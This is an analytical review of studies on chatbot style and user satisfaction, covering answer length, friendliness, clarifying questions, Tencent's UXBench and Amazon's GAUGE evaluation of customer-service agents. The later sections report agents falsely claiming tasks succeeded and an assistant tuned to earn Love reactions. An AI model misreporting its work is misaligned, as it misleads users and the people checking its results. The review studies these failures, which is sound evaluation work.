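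Full sentences did better when the subject was the user's own health data. Participants in *Understanding User Preferences of Voice Assistant Answer Structures for Personal Health Data* (2024) considered full sentences as efficient as shorter answers, even though they took the longest to deliver. The extra words made the answers less ambiguous, so part of the benefit came from content. Participants preferred the assistant to be technical and efficient rather than sociable.

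For *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues, 2019), researchers at Apple had 20 people try a terse and a chatty version of a voice assistant. A hidden human operator chose the assistant's replies. When asked about the next meeting, the terse version said "2 P.M." and the chatty one said "It looks like you have your next meeting after lunch at 2 P.M." Fourteen people (70%) preferred the chatty version, but with so few participants, the true share could be from about 46% to 88%. Preferences differed clearly for directions, weather and web searches, but not for timers or factual questions.

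Participants then used a version that mirrored their chattiness. The operator scored each request from 1 to 5 for chattiness and chose a reply with the same score. Replies about the weather ranged from "74 and clear" to two sentences with advice about bringing a jacket. Average ratings of trust and liking rose from 4.00 before the study to 4.46 afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

This rise is weak evidence for mirroring. Participants first rated the assistant they used in daily life. They gave the second rating after a session with a human operator, who was unlikely to misunderstand a simple request, so they may have trusted that assistant more simply because it worked. The mirroring version also always came last, and there was no comparison group that finished with a different version.

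### Friendliness and personality

A chatbot's friendliness can affect both how well people do and how satisfied they are. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people find an embassy on a map with a chatbot's help. Half used a friendly, encouraging version and half used a brief, businesslike one. Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave directions for the same route.

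The friendly version scored 101.9 for satisfaction and the direct version 95.9, on a questionnaire scored from 19 to 133. The difference is about a third of a point per question on a seven-point scale, and style explained only 3% of the variance in satisfaction. The share of people who found the embassy rose much more, from 62% to 76%.

Encouragement may have kept people trying, but the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when someone seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks, which could have improved success even without the encouragement. The friendlier chatbot was better than the other one on both measures for this task, but another 158 people who received plain written directions without a chatbot succeeded most often.

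Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, gave GPT-4.1 three personalities and tested them on 26 people, mostly young men studying or working in computing. The extraverted version was energetic and sociable, and averaged 146 words per reply. The conscientious version was structured and careful, and averaged 90. The neutral version averaged 115. Each person used a different version for each of three tasks, and rated how much they trusted the assistant and would rely on it.

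| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Choosing a phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Checking a claim about detox diets | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |
| Average | 5.15 | 5.18 | 5.01 |

Within each task, the best and worst personalities were about a point apart, even though the averages in the bottom row are almost equal. Participants' comments suggest why personality made a difference. Follow-up questions helped people who were still working out what they wanted from a holiday, but annoyed those who wanted a quick phone recommendation. One participant who used the extraverted version to choose a phone had expected "more technical dialogue, less emotions".

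Each cell for a single task comes from only eight or nine people, so the ranking within a task could easily change in a larger study. The best personality depended on the task, and this pattern was statistically significant for trust (p = 0.037) but narrowly missed significance for the general rating of the conversation (p = 0.051). Abukar and colleagues did not systematically check whether the answers were correct, so higher trust may not have been deserved.

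### Questions before the answer

An assistant that asks questions first makes the user do more work, which should lower satisfaction if people care mainly about efficiency. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

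The researchers prepared the answers in advance. Everyone in both groups received one correct answer and two that each broke a stated requirement. For example, a person who needed a lock installed within a week might get a recommendation for one that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
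| Time spent reading each answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Satisfaction rose despite the extra step, and most people did not find the questions a burden. But people checked the answers less. Their willingness to accept an answer rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones. They reported the mistake in 30% of faulty answers, compared with 38% without questions, although that difference could be due to chance.

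The questions seem to have created false confidence about the topics they covered. People who got questions accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. Someone who has just told the assistant they want to install the lock themselves, and sees a lock they can install, may not think to check the delivery date.

We can't attribute all of the gain to being asked, because the answers also followed the preferences people had given. Without questions, the assistant chose between the options at random. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11% of answers, so the recommendations evidently suited people better. To separate the two effects, researchers could collect everyone's preferences beforehand and use them in every answer, but have the assistant ask questions in only half of the conversations.

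### What people liked in a health coach

Too many questions can have the opposite effect. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 31 people talk to five chatbots that coached them on sleep, fitness and everyday habits, all running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One mainly gave advice, two mainly asked questions, and two combined questions with timely recommendations. Users broke off more than half of their conversations with each of the two that mainly asked questions, compared with 16% to 26% for the others.

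After each of the 155 conversations, participants rated the coach on a series of statements. In a regression on these ratings, satisfaction rose by 0.22 with each extra point for a realistic and engaging personality, and by 0.21 with each extra point for handling feedback well. It fell by 0.15 with each extra point for exploring the motivation behind a goal. None of the five statements about structured goal-setting, such as whether goals were specific and measurable, had a significant effect.

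Goal-setting may still have been useful. With 31 people and many overlapping ratings, the regression could easily have missed a modest effect. Nobody followed the participants to see whether they slept better or exercised more, which are the results structured goals are supposed to improve. The negative weight for exploring motivation may also come mostly from one unpopular coach, which asked about motivation at length and was slow to give advice.

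Srinivas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that substance mattered more than style, because participants' overall rankings of the coaches matched their rankings on substance more closely than their rankings on style. Substance included understanding the user's goal and giving relevant recommendations, while style included tone, length and empathy. The correlation with overall preference, calculated from the published shares of first and second places, is about 0.98 for substance and 0.93 for style. With only five coaches, these correlations are too close to show which mattered more. The regression and the rankings are both consistent with people wanting useful advice from a coach they enjoy talking to.

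### Do opposite preferences cancel out?

If an informal chatbot gets the same average rating as a formal one, users may not care about formality, or opposing effects may cancel out in the average. The same person may like the warmth but dislike something else about the style, as the mediation analysis of the furniture chatbot suggests. Or some people may prefer informality while others dislike it.

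These possibilities have different consequences for a developer. Suppose informality raises satisfaction by one point for half of users and lowers it by one point for the rest. Switching everyone from formal to informal would leave the average unchanged, as it would if no user cared about formality. Letting users choose would raise the average by half a point, because half would gain a point and the others would keep the formal style they prefer.

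Some evidence suggests that people can have opposite preferences. Gretry, Horváth and colleagues (2017), in *Don't pretend to be my friend!*, found that informal messages from companies on social media could raise or lower trust. According to Liebrecht and colleagues, people found the informality appropriate from familiar brands but inappropriate from unfamiliar ones. In the Apple study, people who described themselves as chatty generally preferred the chatty assistant, while the others generally preferred the terse one. In the personality experiment, relatively extraverted participants also tended to trust the extraverted version more.

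Liebrecht and colleagues looked for the same reversal by giving some participants a chatbot from a well-known furniture brand and others one from an invented brand. Informality lowered ratings of appropriateness by about 0.55 points for the invented brand and by 0.08 for the known one. The difference of 0.47 was not significant, but its standard error was also 0.47, so the true difference could be zero or more than a full point. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial difference, because comparing an effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect equally precisely.

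The spread of the ratings could provide another clue. If people's reactions to informality vary, and are unrelated to how they would rate a formal chatbot, then

variance of informal ratings = variance of formal ratings + variance of individual effects

Quality ratings in the furniture experiment had a standard deviation of 1.28. If formal ratings had that spread and informality moved half the people up a point and half down a point, the standard deviation of informal ratings would be √(1.28² + 1²), or about 1.62. An experiment with 122 people might just detect that increase. If informality moved people only half a point in each direction, the standard deviation would be about 1.37, and the increase would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

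A better test would have each person use both versions several times, on similar tasks and in random order. Researchers could then check whether the people who favoured the informal version in the first half of their sessions also favoured it in the second half. They could run the same check on individual users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

None of these experiments used such a design. The evidence is stronger for differences between tasks than for differences between people, mainly because the slider study was large and found that preferred settings depended on the use. A single default manner may therefore not suit both coding and wellbeing conversations, even if all users have the same tastes. Its repetition can also irritate users in ways a short experiment would miss, and complaints about Tencent's live assistant included its formulaic openings.

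Participants in the personality experiment strongly liked the idea of choosing an assistant's style or having it adapt automatically, but automatic adaptation may be difficult. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants with a memory could learn, over 99 sessions with each of four simulated users, how that user wanted to be treated. Some of the users' preferences differed between work and private life, and some changed over time. Assistants that looked up relevant past conversations chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant without memory. One that kept notes in files did better, but it also used preferences in situations where they did not apply.

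## Tencent's UXBench: what users of a live assistant reject

Few users of a live assistant press the like or dislike button, so developers also look for signs of dissatisfaction in what users do next. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from more than 70,000 logged conversations with Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, and the users had agreed to the use of their logs. The benchmark, released in June 2026, tests whether language models can recognize replies that users disliked and write better ones.

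### Signs of dissatisfaction

Hong and colleagues counted six signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations:

| Sign | Count |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Skimming the reply | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the reply | 187 |
| Pressing dislike | 65 |

A program found repeats and rephrasings by comparing each message with the one before it, and complaints and dismissals by searching for set phrases. It counted a reply as skimmed if

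Δτ / |r| < 0.15 and Δτ < 30 seconds

where Δτ is the time until the user's next message and |r| is the length of the reply. A language model then checked the matches. If |r| is in characters, the limit for a 100-character reply is 15 seconds. From 200 characters upwards the 30-second limit takes over, so anyone who answers an 800-character reply within half a minute counts as having skimmed it.

The researchers set these limits by looking at quick follow-ups that came just before a dislike. But a user who finds the answer in the first line and happily asks something else also fits the rule. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye and mouse movements of 59 people reading chatbot answers. Some read steadily to the end and others barely read at all, so a quick follow-up may reflect reading habits more than opinion.

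Rephrasing is ambiguous too, because someone who rewords a request may be working out what they want. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to label 249,834 conversations with Claude and found some friction in 49.7% of them. The friction often led to a clearer request or a better result, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction.

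Dislikes are easier to interpret but occur in only 0.16% of conversations. The test cases come from 38,331 disliked and 33,253 liked conversations, according to the project's *UXBench* page. If the 0.16% rate held throughout, collecting that many dislikes would take about 24 million conversations.

People who press a feedback button may also differ from those who don't. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that about 0.1% of the messages from the company's assistant received a Love reaction (a heart). These reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bonded with the assistant, and they often ended a conversation on a friendly note. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem that some replies are more likely than others to draw a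 reaction, and that the lack of one does not mean the user disliked the reply.

Comparing faults by their dislikes can understate the ones users miss. Suppose 1,000 users get a padded answer and another 1,000 get a false one. Everyone notices the padding, only 100 notice the error, and one in a hundred of those who notice a fault presses dislike. The log will show ten dislikes for padding and one for falsehood, even if the error would have annoyed users just as much had they all noticed it.

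### From 71,584 conversations to 7,400 test cases

After removing personal details and unsafe material, Hong and colleagues had one language model identify what had gone wrong in a conversation and another score the case from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including credibility and severity. A case passed only if its scores averaged at least 4 and none was below 3. Further checks by models and people left 7,400 cases, most from multi-turn conversations.

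The filter probably removed many dislikes that are hard to explain from the text, such as those from users in a hurry. The remaining reactions are still not easy to predict. Three people with customer service experience each tried to predict the user's reaction to 50 replies, half liked and half disliked. They were right 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Accurate answers and padded ones

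The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write a reason for the user's reaction to each of 1,000 liked and 1,000 disliked replies. They then grouped the reasons and had people check them.

| Reason for a like | Share | Reason for a dislike | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 17.4% | Wordy or repetitive | 34.3% |
| Depth of knowledge | 15.4% | Task incomplete | 24.8% |
| Comprehensive detail | 13.7% | Misunderstood the request | 11.5% |
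| Solved the problem | 12.6% | Factual error | 11.0% |
| Practical guidance | 12.1% | Unreliable information | 10.1% |
| Creative writing | 11.6% | Ignored instructions or format | 2.8% |
| Completed the task | 9.0% | Too little information | 2.2% |
| Emotional support | 8.2% | Other | 3.3% |

Accuracy was narrowly the most common reason for a like, while wordiness was by far the most common reason for a dislike. Hong and colleagues conclude that likes mostly reflect what an assistant can do and dislikes often reflect how it interacts. That conclusion depends on how one separates capability from interaction. Incomplete tasks, misunderstood requests, factual errors and unreliable information together account for 57.4% of dislikes, and all four are failures to give users what they asked for.

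Some of the contrast may also come from the difference between asking why a reply was liked and asking why one was disliked. Nobody has a reason to write "not too long" as the cause of a like when an answer is a sensible length. To show that wordiness causes dislikes, researchers would need to know how many liked replies were also wordy. Disliked replies were not much longer on average, at 836 characters compared with 748 for liked ones.

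Claude, not the users, supplied the reasons, and it gave only one per reply. A model can detect padding from the text alone, but it needs outside knowledge to detect a false date or a non-existent regulation. If a reply was both padded and wrong, Claude may often have detected only the padding.

Still, wordiness is a plausible complaint about a product people use every day, even though longer answers tend to win side-by-side votes on Chatbot Arena. A model also doesn't seem to need to be wordy to be capable. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested models on requests that a short answer would satisfy, and found no consistent rise or fall in unnecessary length among newer or more capable models.

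Users who object to padding may still want detail, so shortening every answer is not the remedy. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, gave seven assistants a short profile of the user. Six responded with shorter answers, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the less often a model trained on users' choices picked the result (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven).

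### Three tests

In the first test, UX Judge, a model predicts the user's reaction to each of 1,000 liked and 1,000 disliked replies. In the second, UX Eval, it answers 4,900 requests for which users had disliked Yuanbao's original answer. In the third, UX Recovery, it replies to 500 users who have just complained.

A reward model, which is trained to predict how people will rate something, scored the new replies in the second and third tests. No user saw those replies. Tencent trained the reward model from its own language model, Hunyuan-3, on 17,106 other replies that users had liked or disliked. The next table gives results for some of the 26 models tested.

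| Model | Liked replies recognized | Disliked replies recognized | Failed requests answered well | Complaints answered well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 44.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.6% | 51.5% | 44.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 65.1% | 30.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 55.7% | 41.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 35.9% | 3.6% |
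| Tencent's scorer | 82.1% | 72.4% | – | – |

### Models overlook disliked replies

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate general model in the first test, with 75.3% of its predictions right. All 26 models recognized liked replies more often than disliked ones, and DeepSeek V3 predicted a like almost every time. The people who tried the same task recognized 72% to 76% of the disliked replies, more than the models did.

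A judge like this would also raise many false alarms. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 replies disappointed their users, Claude Opus 4.7 would find about 62 of them but flag about 98 of the other 900.

The models did worse when given a neutral option, because they chose it for many of the disliked replies. Asking them to first work out who the user was and what that person wanted raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across five models. Examples and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect.

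An LLM judge showed a similar weakness on English conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested it first with planted errors, then with complaints from real chat logs. In the second test, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of cases with the stronger of their two models and in 54% with the weaker one. However, they used another automatic check to decide which answers fixed the problem, and on real conversations that check agreed only weakly with a human annotator.

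### A second attempt at failed requests

Gemini 3.1 Pro led the second test, with 57.1% of its answers counted as good. Claude Opus 4.7, a leading coding model at the time, reached 44.5%. These percentages don't measure how often the models satisfy people in general, because every request in the test had already led to a dislike.

Hong and colleagues compared answers to the same request that had received opposite verdicts, and noticed that their openings often differed. A good answer began "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate", and a weaker one "Thank you for pointing that out. My previous response contained an error." (The originals are in Chinese.) The first admits the mistake directly, while the second sounds like a form letter. But the verdicts came from the scorer, and the answers also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of manner than the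 controlled studies of formality.

Factual errors seem easier to fix than wordiness. UXBench Pro repeated the exercise on 1,000 other failed requests, with newer models and a new scorer. The scorer rated 54.8% of the new answers satisfactory when the original answer had contained a factual error, and 32.8% when it had been too wordy. The 54.8% may be too high, because the scorer could not look anything up and may have missed new errors.

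### Replies to complaints

No model did well in the third test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 12.8%. The test had 500 cases, so the margin of error is about three points either way, and several other models may be just as good.

The researchers sorted the replies by strategy. Apologies made up 46.0%, agreement with the user 28.6%, explanations of the error 14.7% and direct corrections only 3.6%. The researchers suggest that GPT models did poorly because they explained their mistakes instead of fixing them, while Claude models more often acknowledged the complaint or made a joke. However, they compared model families, not the success rates of the strategies. The categories overlap too, because the researchers' example of an apology, "Sorry, I was too verbose just now; here is the direct answer", also promises a correction.

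People do not seem to mind an explanation if a correction follows. Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologized and then resolved it. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but they preferred an empathic apology for biased answers and had no clear preference when the chatbot had made up information.

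### Do newer models satisfy users more?

Hong and colleagues also report that satisfaction improves only weakly as models advance. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between release date and score in the second test was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85. The true relationship could be almost absent or quite strong, so the data don't establish that it is weak.

Release date is also a poor substitute for capability. A company may release a small, cheap model after a large one, and companies differ in how well their models handle Chinese. Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences:

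| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.1% | 6.3 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 34.7% | GPT-5.5, 41.2% | 6.5 points |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.9% | Claude Opus 4.7, 44.5% | 6.6 points |
| DeepSeek | V3, 35.9% | V4 Pro, 49.7% | 13.8 points |

All four companies improved, although not with every release (GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5). But GPT-5.5 scored almost ten points below the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences like this between companies weaken the overall correlation even when each company improves.

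A direct comparison with correctness scores would be more useful. The *UXBench* page reports a correlation of 0.31 between general-capability rankings and UXBench rankings, but doesn't name the capability measure. Hong and colleagues also had nine models answer the requests from three English benchmarks, and describe the resulting rankings as broadly consistent with UXBench. The rank correlations with UXBench, calculated from their published scores, are 0.73, 0.60 and 0.49. Tencent's scorer also graded the English answers, so these figures show that its rankings of models are somewhat similar on other requests, not how satisfaction relates to correctness.

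### How far to trust the scorer

The second and third tests depend on a scorer that predicted 77.2% of users' reactions correctly. That is only 1.9 points better than Claude Opus 4.7, a difference that could be due to chance, although the scorer was more balanced. It mistook 27.6% of disliked replies for liked ones. If it made errors at the same rates on new replies, the share it counted as good would be

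measured share = 0.821 × s + 0.276 × (1 − s)

where s is the share that would really satisfy users. Even if no reply satisfied anyone, the measured share would be 27.6%. Yet every model scored below 13% on complaints, so the error rates must have been different there. One possible reason is that the scorer had learned that conversations containing a complaint usually end in a dislike, and marked down the replies whatever they said. The 12.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often an assistant can win back an annoyed user.

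Five people checked the scorer by comparing 30 pairs of replies, each with one reply it had rated good and one it had rated bad. On average, they agreed with it on 83.3% of pairs. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%, and these pairs are probably easier to judge than most.

Using another company's model as the judge would not solve the problem. Tencent's scorer rated 57.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers as good, while GPT-5.2 rated 41.5% as good and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself rated 95.9% as good. Tencent's scorer did not noticeably favour the related model Hunyuan 3, since that model came tenth of 26.

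The follow-up, UXBench Pro, raises a more serious doubt. Hong and colleagues collected 800 pairs of replies in which a real user had chosen one over the other. A scorer trained on likes and dislikes, much like the one in UXBench, matched the user's choice only 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance. A new scorer trained to compare two replies matched it 76.9% of the time, though it had the advantage of training on similar choices. Human annotators matched it 82.7% of the time. Under the new scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from first among 26 models to last among seven. The requests and most of the competing models had also changed, but a ranking that can shift this much is weak evidence of which assistant people prefer.

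Part of the difficulty is that users want different things. When the researchers gave the new scorer a profile of the user, including age, education and habits, its accuracy on pairs that differed mainly in style rose from 62% to 76%. The profile made no difference on pairs where the choice depended on the user's immediate situation or underlying need.

The best way to check a scorer is to test whether real users react as it predicts. UXBench does not include such a test, but Meta's researchers ran one on a model that predicted Love reactions. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when Meta gave each version to users.

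Han and colleagues then trained the assistant to earn more of these reactions. With the strongest setting, Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but the assistant's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Those scores came from other reward models, not from checking answers, so the assistant did not necessarily become less accurate. Its tone became more bubbly, and too much of this training could make it keep ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

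## Customer-service agents: satisfied ratings for failed tasks

A company can't try out every new version of a customer-service agent on its customers. Many developers therefore have one language model play the customers and another rate the conversations, then release the version with the higher ratings. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), published in September by Amazon researchers, compared such ratings with what the agents had done. People also rated some of the conversations, and they were no less satisfied when the agent had failed the task.

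### How the study worked

The tasks are retail and airline requests from *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. Success again depends on the final state of the database, so a task fails if the agent changes only one of two orders. Airline tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts. In retail tasks, a language model checks other conditions, but this check changed the outcome in only 4.5% of cases.

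Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers. In each conversation that people later rated, it adopted one of six manners: cooperative, impatient, distracted, anxious, terse or haggling. The facts of each request stayed the same, so the customer's manner could make a conversation harder without changing what counted as success.

Bodhwani and colleagues tested two groups of agents. The first had 25 configurations of 13 models from six developers, with all but one of the models run at two randomness settings. These agents held about 3,700 conversations, and their success rates ranged from 28% to 87%. The second group had 12 versions of one agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of them deliberately damaged.

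Three people each read the same 150 conversations from the second group. They saw only the messages a customer would see, and did not know which version had written them or whether the task had succeeded. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" from 1 to 7. Their ratings agreed well.

Language models also rated the conversations in two roles. As a shopper, the model was given the same information as the people and rated how the conversation felt. As a supervisor, it also received the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, and was instructed to prioritize company policy and task completion. The main results come from Claude Opus 4.8.

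### Reading the 57.5% failure rate

The study counted an average rating of 5 or more as satisfied. The published totals give this breakdown:

| People's rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Of the conversations that satisfied the raters, 57.5% had failed, which is almost identical to the failure rate across all conversations. Knowing that the raters liked a conversation therefore does not help to predict whether the task succeeded. The same 57.5% would have made satisfaction a useful sign of success if 90% of all conversations had failed, but would have meant that the raters preferred failures if only 20% had.

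The correlation between satisfaction and success across the 150 conversations was −0.147, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.01. Any positive relationship in conversations like these must therefore be very weak. The raters also judged respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back, and none of these ratings rose noticeably with success.

A third of the agent's versions were damaged on purpose, so the 57.5% does not estimate how often satisfied customers have been let down in real life. Bodhwani and colleagues also compare it with 20%, which they consider a lenient limit for a trustworthy rating, but even random ratings would exceed that limit on a sample where 57.3% of conversations failed. In their mathematics tutoring test, 12 of the 31 conversations that users rated 8 or higher out of 10 ended in a wrong answer. To interpret that result, we would likewise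 need the failure rate among all 50 conversations.

One retail conversation shows how a failure can go unnoticed. A customer asked for all his pending T-shirt orders to be changed to a small purple V-neck. The agent replied, "Both modifications have been completed successfully," but one of the orders had not changed. The people gave the conversation 5.5 on average, and the shopper and the supervisor both gave it 7.

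### Damaging the agent on purpose

The four damaged versions had the same instructions and tools as the others, but they had tight limits on how much they could write, how many steps they could take or how many errors they could make. The table shows averages calculated from the results for each version.

| Versions | Tasks completed | People | Shopper | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard | 66% | 3.85 | 4.66 | 4.26 |
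| Five with mild changes | 64% | 4.36 | 4.67 | 4.23 |
| Four damaged | 5% | 3.35 | 4.11 | 2.25 |

Success almost disappeared, while people's satisfaction fell by only half a point from the standard versions. The supervisor's score fell by two points.

"Nearly flat" is a fair description of the people's averages, but they did notice some of the damage. Three of the four damaged versions got lower ratings than any of the other eight. The exception was a version that had to stop after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, yet people gave it 4.64, the second-highest rating of all 12. Each of its messages read like helpful service, and the conversation ended before the agent had done anything. (Each version's rating comes from only about a dozen conversations, so the exact order is uncertain.)

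### A judge that sees what the agent did

The supervisor predicted success better than the people or the shopper did, but the margin depends on the conversations. The next table compares the failure rate among conversations each rater approved with the overall failure rate in the same set.

| Rater | Conversations | Failed among approved | Failed among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
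| Shopper | The 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Supervisor | The 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Shopper | 25 agents | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Supervisor | 25 agents | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor's approval halved the risk of failure across the 25 agents, but cut it by only about a sixth on the 150 conversations that people had rated. Comparing the supervisor's 20.0% directly with the people's 57.5% would therefore exaggerate the supervisor's advantage.

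Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it is given. But the supervisor was also instructed to look for broken rules and unfinished tasks, while the shopper was rating its satisfaction. Researchers could separate the effect of the evidence from that of the instructions by giving a judge the shopper's transcript and the supervisor's instructions.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five language models as judges of τ²-bench conversations, comparing successes with failures in which the agent had claimed success. Even when given the exact task requirements, no judge had more than a 65% chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 50%. The supervisor in GAUGE did better, at 73%, but Advani's comparison was harder because it left out the failures that agents had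 admitted.

The supervisor made many mistakes about single conversations, but its average scores ranked the 25 agents almost exactly by success rate (rank correlation 0.94). The shopper's averages also ranked the agents fairly well (about 0.84, calculated from the published scores), even though its ratings of single conversations distinguished success from failure no better than chance. The earlier invented example of model-level and conversation-level correlation had the same pattern.

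The ranking was much less reliable for agents of similar ability. The supervisor gave the higher score to the worse agent in 27 (31%) of the 87 pairs whose success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, but in only 0.9% of the 211 pairs further apart. The 95% confidence interval for the 31% runs from 12% to 50%, and random guessing would pick the worse agent 50% of the time, so the supervisor may be much better than guessing on close pairs or no better at all.

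Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct rankings. The supervisor ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first, with a success rate of 84%, although one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 87%. Each rate has a standard error of about three points, so we don't know which agent is better. If two agents are equally good, even a perfect judge will disagree with their measured order half the time. Reliably detecting a true difference between 84% and 87% would take roughly 2,000 conversations with each agent, and the study had about 150.

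When developers compare a new version of an agent with the current one, the two usually perform about equally well. A cheap automatic rating can show that an update has broken the agent, but it can't reliably show which of two good versions completes slightly more tasks.

### Failures that the conversation hides

When an agent wrongly claims success, a customer who sees only the conversation has little reason to doubt it. Advani searched 9,876 τ²-bench conversations for such claims. The agent claimed success in its last message in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telephone-support tasks. In the telephone-support tasks, the simulated customer can check whether the phone works, which probably explains much of the difference, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

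*OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents in office software, describes a failure that is even harder to see. A user asked an agent to turn off automatic email replies. The agent entered text in a yes-or-no setting, and the software treats any text as a yes. The agent reported success and quoted the new setting as proof, but the replies stayed on.

*PersonaCUABench* tested whether satisfaction falls once users discover a failure. Its simulated users asked agents to do tasks on copies of real websites, such as sending an email or booking a stay. Each user rated the result from 1 to 5 when the agent handed it over, and again after seeing what had changed on the site. For failed tasks, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39. The chance that a successful task got a higher rating than a failed one rose from 62% to 76%.

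The drop is partly misleading because some users had told the agent to stop before the last step. For example, a cautious user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. One agent drafted the offer and stopped. The user rated it 5, but the task counted as failed because the agent hadn't sent the offer. The next table separates such cases among 343 failures on tasks that the same agent had completed when given the original instruction.

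| Type of failure | Number | Rating at handover | Rating after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped as the user had asked | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 |
| Other, with a false or misleading report | 75 | 3.47 | 2.63 |
| Other, with an accurate report | 130 | 3.13 | 2.31 |

The average rating fell most for agents that did as they were told, probably because of a flaw in the simulation. The simulated user still had the original instruction, which asked for the last step. For the other 205 failures, the average still fell substantially, from 3.25 to 2.42.

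Agents that misreported the outcome got ratings 0.34 points higher than those that reported it accurately. The gap was still 0.32 points after users had checked the outcome, so the false reports may explain little of it. Perhaps the agents that misreported had got further with the task before they failed.

PersonaCUABench therefore supports the explanation that users often miss failures, at least for simulated users. The voice-assistant study also fits this explanation, because a panel on the screen showed each completed step and satisfaction closely followed the completed steps across systems. GAUGE fits it too, but its raters may also have suspected some failures and ignored them, as their instructions allowed. Showing the same raters the database afterwards and asking them to rate the conversation again would test the explanation directly.

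### Would customers rate differently?

The raters in GAUGE had no order or flight at stake, so real customers might notice failures more often. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to real customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people play the customer in τ-bench tasks. Each person talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2 and then rated their own conversation.

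The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. They judged 67% of those that passed to be successful, and the other 33% to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The two groups of conversations got almost the same ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality. So taking part in the conversation did not make people much better at recognizing failure.

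These participants were still only acting as customers. A person who has really paid for two T-shirts will eventually notice if the wrong one arrives, and may then become much less satisfied than their rating at the end of the chat suggested. All of these studies except PersonaCUABench measured satisfaction only at the end of the chat, as most customer surveys do.

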